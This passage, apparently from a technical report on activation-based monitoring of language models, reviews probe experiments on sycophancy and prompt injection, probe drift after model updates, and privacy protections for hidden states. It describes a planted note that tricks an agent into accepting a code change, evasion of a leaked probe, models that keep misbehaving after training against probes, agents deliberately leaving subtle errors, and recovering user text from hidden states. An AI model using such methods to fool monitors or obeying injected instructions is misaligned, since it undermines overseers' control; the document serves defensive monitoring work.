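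The other task concerns prompt injection. An AI agent retrieves a proposed code change and accepts or rejects it. The retrieved material includes a planted note with a claim that a human has already approved the change and an instruction to accept it. The monitor receives only cases where the agent accepted the change, and predicts whether the agent would have rejected it without the note.

The monitor is a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They switch on only after the conversation ends, when the software asks the model whether the answer would have changed. They can use the keys and values from the whole conversation without changing them. To check that such a monitor can find information that isn't in the text, the researchers either added a random vector to a hidden state or subtracted it. The monitor learned to tell which they had done.

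They then trained separate monitors on four versions of each conversation. All four had to predict the behaviour of the original run:

- **Original:** the exact conversation, replayed.
- **Paraphrased:** another model rewords the user's text, and in the coding task the tool's result also changes format.
- **Serialised:** the wording stays the same, but the whole conversation appears inside one user message.
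- **System-prompted:** the conversation stays the same, but an added system prompt explains that it is a replay.

They also tested two simpler methods. One asks the untrained model whether its answer would have changed. The other, the **logit margin**, uses only the probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.55 and the other answer 0.45, the margin is −0.20, and the hint may well have changed the model's answer. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the margin is −4.6, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint.

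These are the average AUROCs over five training runs:

| Method | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | Injection, Qwen3-14B | Injection, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
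| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Monitors trained on the original hidden states beat all three altered versions in every column, but never led the best altered version by more than 0.014, which means ranking 14 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. For Gemma-4-12B on sycophancy, the confidence intervals for the lead over the serialised and system-prompted versions include zero. Exact wording mattered more than exact computation, since paraphrasing lowered scores by between 0.02 and 0.10.

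The logit margin did surprisingly well on sycophancy for such a simple number, and a third party can compute it whenever the host returns token probabilities. But it is unreliable. On injection, it was barely better than chance for Qwen3-14B but scored slightly higher than the monitor with the original hidden states for Gemma-4-12B. The difference for Gemma could be noise, and its dataset was less than half the size of the others.

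The original hidden states helped more when rewording an anecdote changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and with it the correct label. This happened in 172 of Qwen3-14B's 985 test cases. The model's decision in these cases depends on details of wording that a reader would probably consider unimportant. All the methods did worse on them, and the logit margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Monitors with the original hidden states still had the highest average for every model, often by a wider margin than before.

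Original hidden states also helped Qwen3-14B's monitor predict, before the model had seen any hint, whether a hint would change its answer. So the benefit doesn't come only from detecting that the model is following a hint.

These results are encouraging for a firm that replays transcripts. An exact replay reproduces the original hidden states, and adding an extra system prompt lowers a monitor's performance only slightly. But Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor on the same altered format they tested it on. Performance could drop much more if a firm trains its probe on correctly formatted conversations and then replays live ones in the wrong format.

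The results are weaker evidence about surrogates, because all three altered versions still use the same model's hidden states. They also cover only single-token answers from models with written reasoning switched off. An agent that works for hours makes many connected decisions, and no single margin between two answers describes them. The injection test included only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly every change. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why the original hidden states help.

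### What other comparisons found

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from hidden states on a similar question. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. AI agents then had to predict from the transcript whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Some could also use one of three tools that describe hidden states in words or labelled features, but none of the tools improved their predictions.

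This is consistent with the results of Oldfield and colleagues, who trained their monitors on thousands of labelled examples of one behaviour, whereas Karvonen and colleagues tested general-purpose tools. These tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the most verbose tool's descriptions included a claim that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the relevant cases. The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide something. The difference may be that a transcript contains most of the clues to an ordinary mistake but few clues to a secret learned in training.

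Hidden states should therefore help most with detecting lies, but the evidence is divided. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones when the transcripts had the same structure. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a comparison of detectors on seven kinds of lie, in which every detector failed most often on lies that the transcript alone couldn't reveal. The paper also notes that some of the best results for lie-detecting probes, with AUROCs of 0.96 and above, come from datasets where the deception is visible in the text. Probes built for one type of deception do better than general ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

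Many comparisons use a weak text monitor, which exaggerates the value of hidden states. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe predicted which of an agent's attempts would fail so that the operator could stop them early. In one setting it saved 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe brought no further gain. This is good evidence that the probe outperforms simple behavioural features, but a language model that read the whole transcript might have done much better than the simple monitor.

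Sometimes the test used to evaluate a probe is too easy. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) reports near-perfect detection of attacks from hidden states. On one dataset, though, a classifier did just as well using the vectors from before the first layer, where the model has done no processing. The attacks used different words from the harmless prompts, and that was enough to tell them apart. Anyone evaluating a probe can run the same check in a few minutes.

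Unlike a probe on a firm's own copy of a model, a text monitor can refuse to review a step, and such comparisons can hide this weakness. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on sabotage by AI agents, some commercial models refused to review certain steps, or their providers blocked the request. For some monitors, the researchers counted a refusal as the highest level of suspicion. A firm that did the same would get a false alarm whenever a monitor refused to review a harmless step.

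Gao's design is a good way to test whether hidden states improve monitoring in a particular deployment. It compares a strong text monitor, a probe and a combination of the two on the same cases. If the combination is no better than the text monitor alone, the hidden states have added nothing useful for that task.

### Where text is enough

On present evidence, the transcript is enough when the harm lies in the words or actions themselves, as with requests for dangerous help, instructions planted in a document, personal information and destructive commands. It is also enough for the hospital's original concern, whether a wrong answer could injure a patient, because that depends on the conversation and not on which model is in it. The firm should test a surrogate's probe and an ordinary text monitor on unfamiliar data to choose between them. Both will make mistakes, but not because they lack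 access to the closed model's hidden states.

Text probably also provides most of the evidence needed to tell whether a hint or a planted instruction changed a decision. Oldfield and colleagues' results support this only for short answers and for monitors that use the same model. Close decisions are the exception, and for those a firm should replay the exact conversation if it can.

It is an open question whether the transcript alone is enough to detect deception, hidden goals and deliberately poor work, especially when the developer withholds the model's reasoning. If a closed coding agent writes the expected test answers into a hospital's dose calculator, a text monitor can find them in the code. If the agent deliberately leaves a subtle error, the transcript may look the same as one with an honest mistake, and only the developer can check whether the model's hidden states differ between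 the two cases.

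## Keeping a monitor valid when the model changes

The company hosting the hospital's model may fine-tune, quantise or replace it without telling the outside firm whose probe the host runs. The probe will still return a score for every conversation, because its arithmetic works on any vector of the right length, so no error message will appear even if the scores have become meaningless.

### Why a probe fits only one model

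Each weight in a probe applies to one position in one model's hidden state. The toy probe with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1 gave the hidden state (1.2, −0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.90. A new version of the model might store the same three numbers with the first two swapped, making the hidden state (−0.6, 1.2, 0.4). If the later layers are adjusted to match the new order, the model writes the same text as before. But w · h is now −1.2 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −2.2, and adding b gives −3.2. The score falls to 0.04, so the probe no longer raises an alarm even though the hidden state contains the same information.

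There is no reason to expect models from different companies to order the entries of their hidden states the same way, even when the hidden states have the same length. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 entries, so a probe trained on one can run on the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this with probes for multiple-choice questions in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. The average AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

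A fine-tuned model starts with the original model's coordinates, which then shift during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A probe can also fail when the weights stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested methods that adapt a model by placing trained vectors ahead of the text. A probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under the original prompt scored between 0.16 and 0.73 under the adapted prompts, and padding of the same length caused a similar drop. The hospital should therefore retest its probe after rewriting the model's standing instructions.

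### Losses after fine-tuning and quantisation

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The fine-tuning updates used LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of the whole model. A host can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantised model. Duan tested each probe at six layers with five training samples, and called a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC a big drop:

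| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes with a big drop | Probes left with an AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which probably explains why it disturbs the hidden states so little. However, Bakker and Louizos found that 4-bit quantisation lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B by an average of 0.036, with most of the drop at one layer. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC barely changed.

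The damage also depended on what the probe detects. These medians cover all twelve updates, so they include the mild effects of quantisation:

| Probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
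| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

The high-stakes probe is closest to the hospital's. Its AUROC barely changed, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 points, so an operator who watched only the AUROC would have missed most of the decline. The recall figures are rough because Duan's test sets had at most 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one or two false alarms. The high-stakes messages also came from templates, which real patients don't follow.

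Losses in live use could be larger, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate assumes that the operator resets the threshold after the update. If an update lowers every raw score by 2, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a conversation that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.55 and no longer reaches a threshold of 0.8. Losses could also be larger for probes on the model's replies, since most of Duan's probes score prompts. In a smaller test, fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.082 for probes on replies and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

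The ranking of the four probes is unreliable. The last one looks safe in Duan's results, but Bakker and Louizos used the same dataset and found that ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 after they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests. The two experiments used different training data for the update, and a third party rarely knows what data a host used.

### Realigning a probe without new labels

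When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The models still represented the property, but in a different direction. That makes a cheaper repair possible:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions, and pair up the hidden states.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new hidden state into something close to the old one.
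3. Apply the old probe to the result, so that the score becomes sigmoid(w · Ah + b).

In the toy example, the matrix A swaps the first two entries back. The operator can also build A into the probe, since w · Ah = (Aᵀw) · h. The toy probe's weights become (−1, 2, 0.5), and the score for (−0.6, 1.2, 0.4) returns to 0.90. The host then only has to install the new weights.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The probes for personal information had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar recovery in all nine of its cases. It also reports that a pure rotation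 of the coordinates fixes only about half of the drift.

The firm needs the old version's hidden states, so it should store them for a fixed set of texts before the host changes the model. If the new version is the host's private fine-tune, the firm also needs the host's help. The host can either run those texts through the new version and return the hidden states, or fit the matrix itself.

### Describing a hidden state by its angles

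Realignment works between two versions of one model. Bakker and Louizos, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, wanted a probe that could move to an unrelated model. They used **relative representations**, an earlier idea that describes each example by its position among a set of reference examples. The steps are:

1. Choose a set of reference texts, called **anchors**, and run them through the first model.
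2. Run a new text through the same model, and measure the angle between its hidden states and those of each anchor.
3. Train the probe on these angles, using labelled texts.
4. Run the same anchors through the second model, measure each new text's angles there, and apply the probe unchanged.

For k anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description of a text x is

R(x) = [θ(x, a₁), …, θ(x, aₖ)], where θ(x, a) = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) )

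The vector g(x) is made by joining the hidden states from every layer. The list R(x) has k entries whatever the size of the model. Joining the layers means the firm doesn't have to guess which layer of one model corresponds to layer 31 of another.

Take two anchors, a harmless question about visiting hours and a dangerous question about a drug dose. Model A produces vectors with two entries and model B vectors with three:

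| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting-hours anchor | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Drug-dose anchor | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| New message | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1, 1.6) |
| Angles to the two anchors | 53° and 37° | 56° and 35° |

A probe trained on model A might have the weights (0.1, −0.1) and no bias, so its score rises as a message moves away from visiting hours and towards drug doses. The raw score is 5.3 − 3.7 = 1.6 on model A and 5.6 − 3.5 = 2.1 on model B. The sigmoid converts these to 0.83 and 0.89, which both pass a threshold of 0.8. An ordinary probe could not run on both models, because their vectors have different lengths.

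Rotating all of a model's vectors together doesn't change the angles between them, so comparing angles removes some of the differences between models. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so only a test can show whether their angles are similar enough.

### How well the transferred probes work

Bakker and Louizos tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on trivia questions and on harmful replies. For the harmful replies, they took prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat collections and labelled the models' replies with Llama Guard. They also used four models with up to 12 billion parameters for a third task, which was to predict after 128 tokens whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct.

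They measured transfer in two ways. The direct result averages the probes from all the other models. For the selected result, they tested each probe on the remaining source models first and used the one that transferred best, which requires no labels from the new model. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Probe trained on the same model | Direct transfer | Selected transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
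| Harmful replies, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solutions | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| Right answer, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Right answer, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |

The paper's headline is that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the AUROC above chance. For Toxic-chat the calculation is

(0.836 − 0.5) / (0.875 − 0.5) = 90%

The 85% holds for the average of each group of tasks, not for every task. BeaverTails keeps 81% and TruthfulQA 59%.

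Recall fell further than AUROC did. At a false-positive rate of 10%, recall on BeaverTails fell from 82% for a probe trained on the same model to 64% for the selected transfer. It fell from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat and from 49% to 39% for maths. On TruthfulQA, the directly transferred probes reached only 37%. If the hospital's probe behaved as on BeaverTails, it would catch about 13 of the 20 dangerous conversations a day instead of 16, and it would raise 1,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a threshold that strict would catch fewer dangerous conversations.

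The BeaverTails figures are uncertain because harmful replies were rare. They made up 2% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, or about four in a test set of 200.

Some probes did not transfer to other models. On TruthfulQA, every probe trained on another model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. On models from other families, selected BeaverTails probes scored 0.79 on OLMo-3-7B but only 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B. For maths, the transferred probe scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model.

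Bakker and Louizos looked for warning signs that need no labels, such as how closely the anchors' arrangement in one model matches that in the other, but none reliably predicted failure. A firm can move a probe without labelled data from the new model, but it needs some to test whether the move succeeded. Testing the probe still takes fewer labels than training a new one.

Despite these failures, a probe trained on a small model can work on a much larger one. On MMLU questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. If transfer from small to large also works for harmful conversations, which the study did not test at that scale, a small firm could do much of its development on a cheap model.

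### Anchored probes after an update

Anchors also help when a host fine-tunes the same model. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, training LoRA and QLoRA adapters on 256 or 512 examples:

| Model | Loss in AUROC, ordinary probes | Loss in AUROC, anchored probes on six layers together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

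Part of the anchored probes' advantage may come from combining six layers, since each ordinary probe reads only one. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary ones in all four settings, by up to 0.130. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers, so it can't separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of combining layers.

After an update, the firm can keep the anchors' original hidden states, because recomputing them with the updated model didn't reliably improve the six-layer probes and sometimes made them worse.

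### Methods that learn an adapter for each model

Other systems learn to translate between models' activations. ACT-ViT, which detects false statements in a model's output, passes each model's hidden states through a linear layer trained for that model, then through a larger shared network that classifies the output. Its developers trained the shared network on labelled examples from several models and datasets.

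*ActMap* (2026), which reproduced the system for comparison, reports that it keeps the first 100 tokens of the output and merges the layers into eight groups. This produces an input of about 6.5 MB for a model like Llama-3.1-8B. A long agent session would therefore need a different way of choosing tokens. The reproduction also searched 24 configurations for the best one.

A learned adapter can correct differences that angles can't, such as those that made the maths probe fail on GPT-OSS-20B, but it requires collecting data from every new model and training on it. Another method trains a separate bridge for each pair of models, so six models need 30 bridges if each direction counts as a separate pair. Bakker and Louizos compare these requirements but not the methods' accuracy, so a firm with labelled data from the new model should first try training an ordinary probe on that data.

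### The access that transfer still needs

The anchored probes in the transfer results above need hidden states from every layer, both for the anchors and for each conversation they monitor. If the host exposes only one layer, the firm can measure the angles there instead. Bakker and Louizos found that single-layer probes transferred about as well, but the firm must choose a suitable layer in each model. Either way, the hidden states must come from the monitored model, not a surrogate.

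For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 entries per hidden state, 600 anchors covering all layers take up about 790 MB, and the host computes them once. A monitor that judges replies then compares every token with every anchor, which takes about 390 million multiplications per token. That is roughly 0.6% of the model's own computation, but 48,000 times as much as a linear probe needs. The host can do all of this inside the serving engine and send out only the score.

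The method could also let an outside firm supply a probe for a closed model without seeing the model's hidden states. The firm would train the probe on open models and give the developer the anchor texts and a few hundred weights, so the developer wouldn't have to train anything. The firm would still have to send labelled test conversations and check the scores, because some transfers to unfamiliar models failed.

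### A re-validation routine

The firm should keep a fixed test set of labelled conversations that it never uses for training. With 200 dangerous conversations, a measured recall of 80% is accurate to within about 6 points. On 1,000 harmless conversations, a monitor with a long-run false-positive rate of 1% will usually raise between 4 and 17 false alarms. If the probe judges replies, the dangerous conversations need to include some replies from the new version of the model, because a fine-tuned model may write differently.

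The firm can also run a smaller check every day by asking the host to score the same 50 recorded conversations, replies included, and comparing the results with stored ones. Apart from rounding, the same model should give the same text the same score, so any larger difference means that the model, its settings or the probe's installation has changed. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study a version of Llama fine-tuned for security work. Averages over each family of inputs showed which families had changed most, but the method couldn't reliably identify which individual inputs the model would get wrong. The firm should likewise compare averages for each type of conversation.

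The **distribution of live scores** gives a different warning. If the hospital's monitor normally raises about 109 alarms a day, the number will rarely go above 130 or below 88 by chance. A larger change could come from the patients, for example during a flu outbreak, or from the model. If the scores of the recorded conversations have also changed, the host has changed something; otherwise, the traffic has probably shifted.

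*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training a model against a fixed probe can lower the probe's score while the bad behaviour continues. Fewer alarms therefore do not necessarily mean that the model is behaving better.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or a new or merged adapter | Run the full test set before the new version takes live traffic. Realign the probe if it has lost recall, then reset the threshold. Retrain with labels if that isn't enough |
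| Quantisation or another number format | Score the recorded conversations, and run the full test set if they move |
| New system prompt or chat template | Run the full test set with the new prompt in place |
| A different model | Train a new probe, or test an anchored one on labelled conversations from the new model |
| Recorded scores move without notice | Ask the host what changed, and treat the change as fine-tuning until it answers |

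A firm with many probes may not have time to test them all at once. Duan trained a predictor that ranks probes by how much performance they are likely to lose, using only information available before the update. When only 30% of the probes could be tested, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. The firm can use the ranking to decide which probes to test first, but it still needs to test the rest.

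None of this works well if the firm learns about a change from its own alarms. The contract with the host should include these terms:

- The host records an identifier for the exact weights, adapters, number format, chat template and engine version with every score.
- It gives two weeks' notice of any change to these, and reports an emergency change within a day.
- It lets the firm run its test set on the new version before the switch.
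- It keeps the old version available until the firm has collected the hidden states it needs for realignment.
- It doesn't let the probe block replies, or clear them without another check, until the probe has passed on the new version.

The hospital has to rely on its text monitor until the probe passes the firm's tests, so it has a reason to get enough notice from the host for the firm to finish them before the switch.

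## Protecting hidden states and proving that the monitor ran

A host that accepts those contract terms still holds the hidden states of patients' messages, and only the host can directly observe whether the probe ran. So the hospital needs protection against leaks and a way to check the host's reports.

### Turning hidden states back into text

A hidden state identifies the text that produced it, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer, randomly initialised and trained in the ordinary way, has zero probability of producing the same hidden state at the last token for two different prompts. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same hidden state.

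To recover a message this way, an attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states of every token at one layer. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so the attacker can work from left to right. The attacker runs candidates for the first token through a copy of the model until one produces the recorded hidden state, then keeps that token and searches for the second. For a message of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 1 million trials (20 × 50,000), whereas guessing the whole message at once would take up to 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴.

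SIPIT, the researchers' algorithm, uses the model's gradients to try promising candidates first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Quantising the model gave no protection in tests on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where SIPIT recovered every 10-token prompt in about 2 and 9 minutes respectively. If the rate for Llama held for longer texts, recovering a 1,000-token conversation would take about 15 hours, which is too slow for reading everyone's messages but fast enough for reading one patient's.

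Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most mistakes involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly, so a drug's name in a patient's message would be more exposed than the word "the". The attacker can also tell where a reconstruction went wrong, because a wrong token makes the recomputed hidden states differ sharply from the recorded ones.

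Exporting less data makes the attack harder. Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method for recovering a prompt from its last hidden state alone, although their proof implies that this state contains the information needed. Słowikowski and Majewski, however, cite earlier work that trained a second model to reconstruct a sentence from a single vector. Token probabilities can leak text too. The method in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) recovered hidden prompts from next-token probabilities, often approximately and sometimes word for word.

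With a closed model, an outside firm lacks the weights it would need to run SIPIT. But if it can send its own texts through the model, it can collect pairs of texts and hidden states and train a second model to recover text from hidden states. Exporting several layers also makes it easier to reconstruct the model's weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) warns that exposing a model's intermediate values at several points lets an attacker recover the weights of each segment by ordinary regression, without solving for the whole model at once. A developer that must export hidden states should therefore export one layer rather than several neighbouring ones.

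An outside firm should handle exported hidden states as it would handle patients' messages. It should encrypt them, restrict who can read them and delete them on the same date as the text. A host that has promised not to store text shouldn't store hidden states either. To realign a probe after a model update, the firm can keep hidden states from invented test conversations instead of real ones.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules for prompts should also apply to hidden states. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that a language model's weights don't contain personal data. The researchers point out that this view concerns training data, not the hidden states of a live conversation.

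### Keeping hidden states at the host

The hospital can choose among four protections:

| Protection | What it hides, and from whom | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host exports only scores | Text and hidden states from the outside firm | Almost none | The firm can't tell whether the scores are genuine |
| Host runs the firm's own probe | Text and hidden states from the firm | Installation and testing | The host can read and copy the probe |
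| Model and probe run in a trusted execution environment | Text and hidden states from the host's staff as well as the firm | Special hardware, and a new check after every software update | Flaws in the hardware, and traffic that never enters the environment |
| Firm runs the probe on encrypted hidden states | Hidden states from the firm, and the probe's weights from the host | About 0.1 seconds and 2 MB per vector in one test | The key holder gets the score and can work out the weights |

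Scores can reveal some of the text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits of information, so an unrounded 32-bit score for every token could considerably narrow down the text for someone who has both the model and the probe. A score rounded to two decimal places carries less than 7 bits, and a yes-or-no alarm for the whole conversation carries one. If the firm needs only alarms, the host should send nothing else. Even an alarm is medical information if someone can connect it to a patient.

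Running the firm's own probe on the host's servers works best when the firm trusts the host with the probe's weights. The main danger is that the probe could leak to people who want to evade the monitor. Someone with the probe and a copy of an open-weight model can rewrite a harmful request until its score falls below the threshold, without sending the host any messages.

### Trusted execution environments

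With either of these protections, the host's own staff may still be able to read patients' messages. A **trusted execution environment** is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The machine's owner can't read its memory, and the hardware can prove to outsiders which program it started. This proof is called **remote attestation**, and the hospital could use it as follows:

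1. The hospital, the host and the firm agree on the program, including the serving engine and the code that runs the probe. The firm builds the program from its source code and calculates its **measurement**, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The host starts the program in the environment. The hardware measures what it has loaded, and the program creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the environment.
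3. The hospital's software sends a random number, so that the host can't reply with an old report.
4. The hardware writes a report containing the measurement, the public key and the random number. It signs the report with a key that the chip's maker built in.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the measurement against the firm's.
6. If everything matches, the hospital's software encrypts the patient's message with the public key. Only the program in the environment can decrypt it.

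The program should also check the hashes of the model's weights and the probe as it loads them. Otherwise, the host could run the approved program with a different probe. (A **hash** is a short code calculated from data, and the measurement is one example.)

*Trusted Execution Environment for Decentralized Process Mining* (2023) follows the same order in a system for analysing several organisations' records together, where each organisation sends its records only after verifying the signed report. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a way to do this for many users at once. A key service gives decryption keys only to approved programs, and users' devices check that the approvals appear in a public log before uploading anything. A host with thousands of customers could use such a log so that each hospital doesn't need its own outside firm to check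 every version.

MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, sees trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a way to prevent misuse without anyone reading users' chats. Its paper *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests requiring every run of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log. An activation monitor could be one of those filters.

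This is harder for a large model that runs on many GPUs, because the protection has to cover every GPU that holds hidden states and the connections between them. Hosts also update their serving engines often, and every update changes the measurement, so somebody has to review the new code before customers can trust it. Attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from trusted environments through side channels, such as small differences in timing. Even a perfect environment proves only that the approved program started, not that the host sends all its traffic to that program.

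### Computing on encrypted hidden states

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. If Enc(x) is the encrypted form of x, then Enc(x) + Enc(y) decrypts to x + y, and 3 × Enc(x) decrypts to 3x. A linear probe's raw score, w · h + b, needs only these operations. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains that additions and multiplications alone can't express functions like the sigmoid, which need an extra procedure. It is simpler to let the key holder apply the sigmoid after decrypting the score.

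The host would encrypt a hidden state and send it to the outside firm. The firm would multiply the encrypted entries by its secret weights, add the bias and return the encrypted score, which the host would decrypt. The firm would learn neither the hidden state nor the score.

Kaur, Cachet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval*, measured how fast and accurate this calculation is with a linear classifier for false health claims. The classifier's input is 1,324 numbers that describe a text. These come from sentence-embedding models and word statistics, not from a language model's hidden states. Encrypting the numbers, scoring them and decrypting the result took about 122 milliseconds on a laptop, and each query sent 2.13 MB. Accuracy was 97.1% with and without encryption.

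At that rate, scoring every token of one day's 10,000 hospital conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, would take 14 days of laptop time and 21 TB of traffic. If the probe averages over tokens, the host can average the hidden states first, because the average of w · h equals w · the average of h. Scoring one encrypted vector per conversation then takes about 20 minutes and 21 GB a day. This shortcut doesn't work for a probe that takes the highest score or uses attention. A hidden state of 8,192 entries should still fit in one encrypted message with the settings that Kaur and colleagues used, though the calculation might take somewhat longer.

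*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that uses encryption in monitoring AI agents. Software that the user trusts turns an agent's next action and its context into a vector and encrypts it. An outside service compares this vector with encrypted examples of unsafe actions. The user's software then decrypts the similarities and uses the highest to decide whether to allow the action. One comparison with 16 examples took 0.176 seconds, and encryption changed no decision in 760 test records. On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 out of 1.

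Encryption alone does not stop the host from recovering the firm's probe. Luo and colleagues note that a key holder who can submit any vector can recover the service's secret examples. The host could likewise submit chosen vectors to recover a probe one weight at a time, just as an outsider who chooses a probe's weights can read a hidden state. A probe with 8,192 weights and a bias would take 8,193 queries. The firm can limit the number of queries, but a host with 10,000 real conversations a day could hide these queries among them.

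The other weakness is that only the monitored party receives the result and the monitor can't verify it, which *Sharing The Secret* (2026) points out about earlier systems of this kind. The host could decrypt an alarm and not report it. If the host encrypted the hidden states with the hospital's public key instead, the hospital would receive the score directly. But the host could still encrypt the hidden state of a harmless message in place of the real one.

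*Sharing The Secret* proposes splitting the work among several monitors. For a linear probe, the simplest version splits the hidden state into two parts that look random. With the toy probe w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the hidden state (1.2, −0.6, 0.4), the host could send one firm (5, 2, −3) and another (−3.8, −2.6, 3.4), which add up to the hidden state. The firms calculate 6.5 and −3.3, which sum to w · h = 3.2, though neither firm received the hidden state. A real system draws the parts from a range that makes each one useless on its own. The protection disappears if the two firms share their data. In this simple version, both firms must also have the probe's weights.

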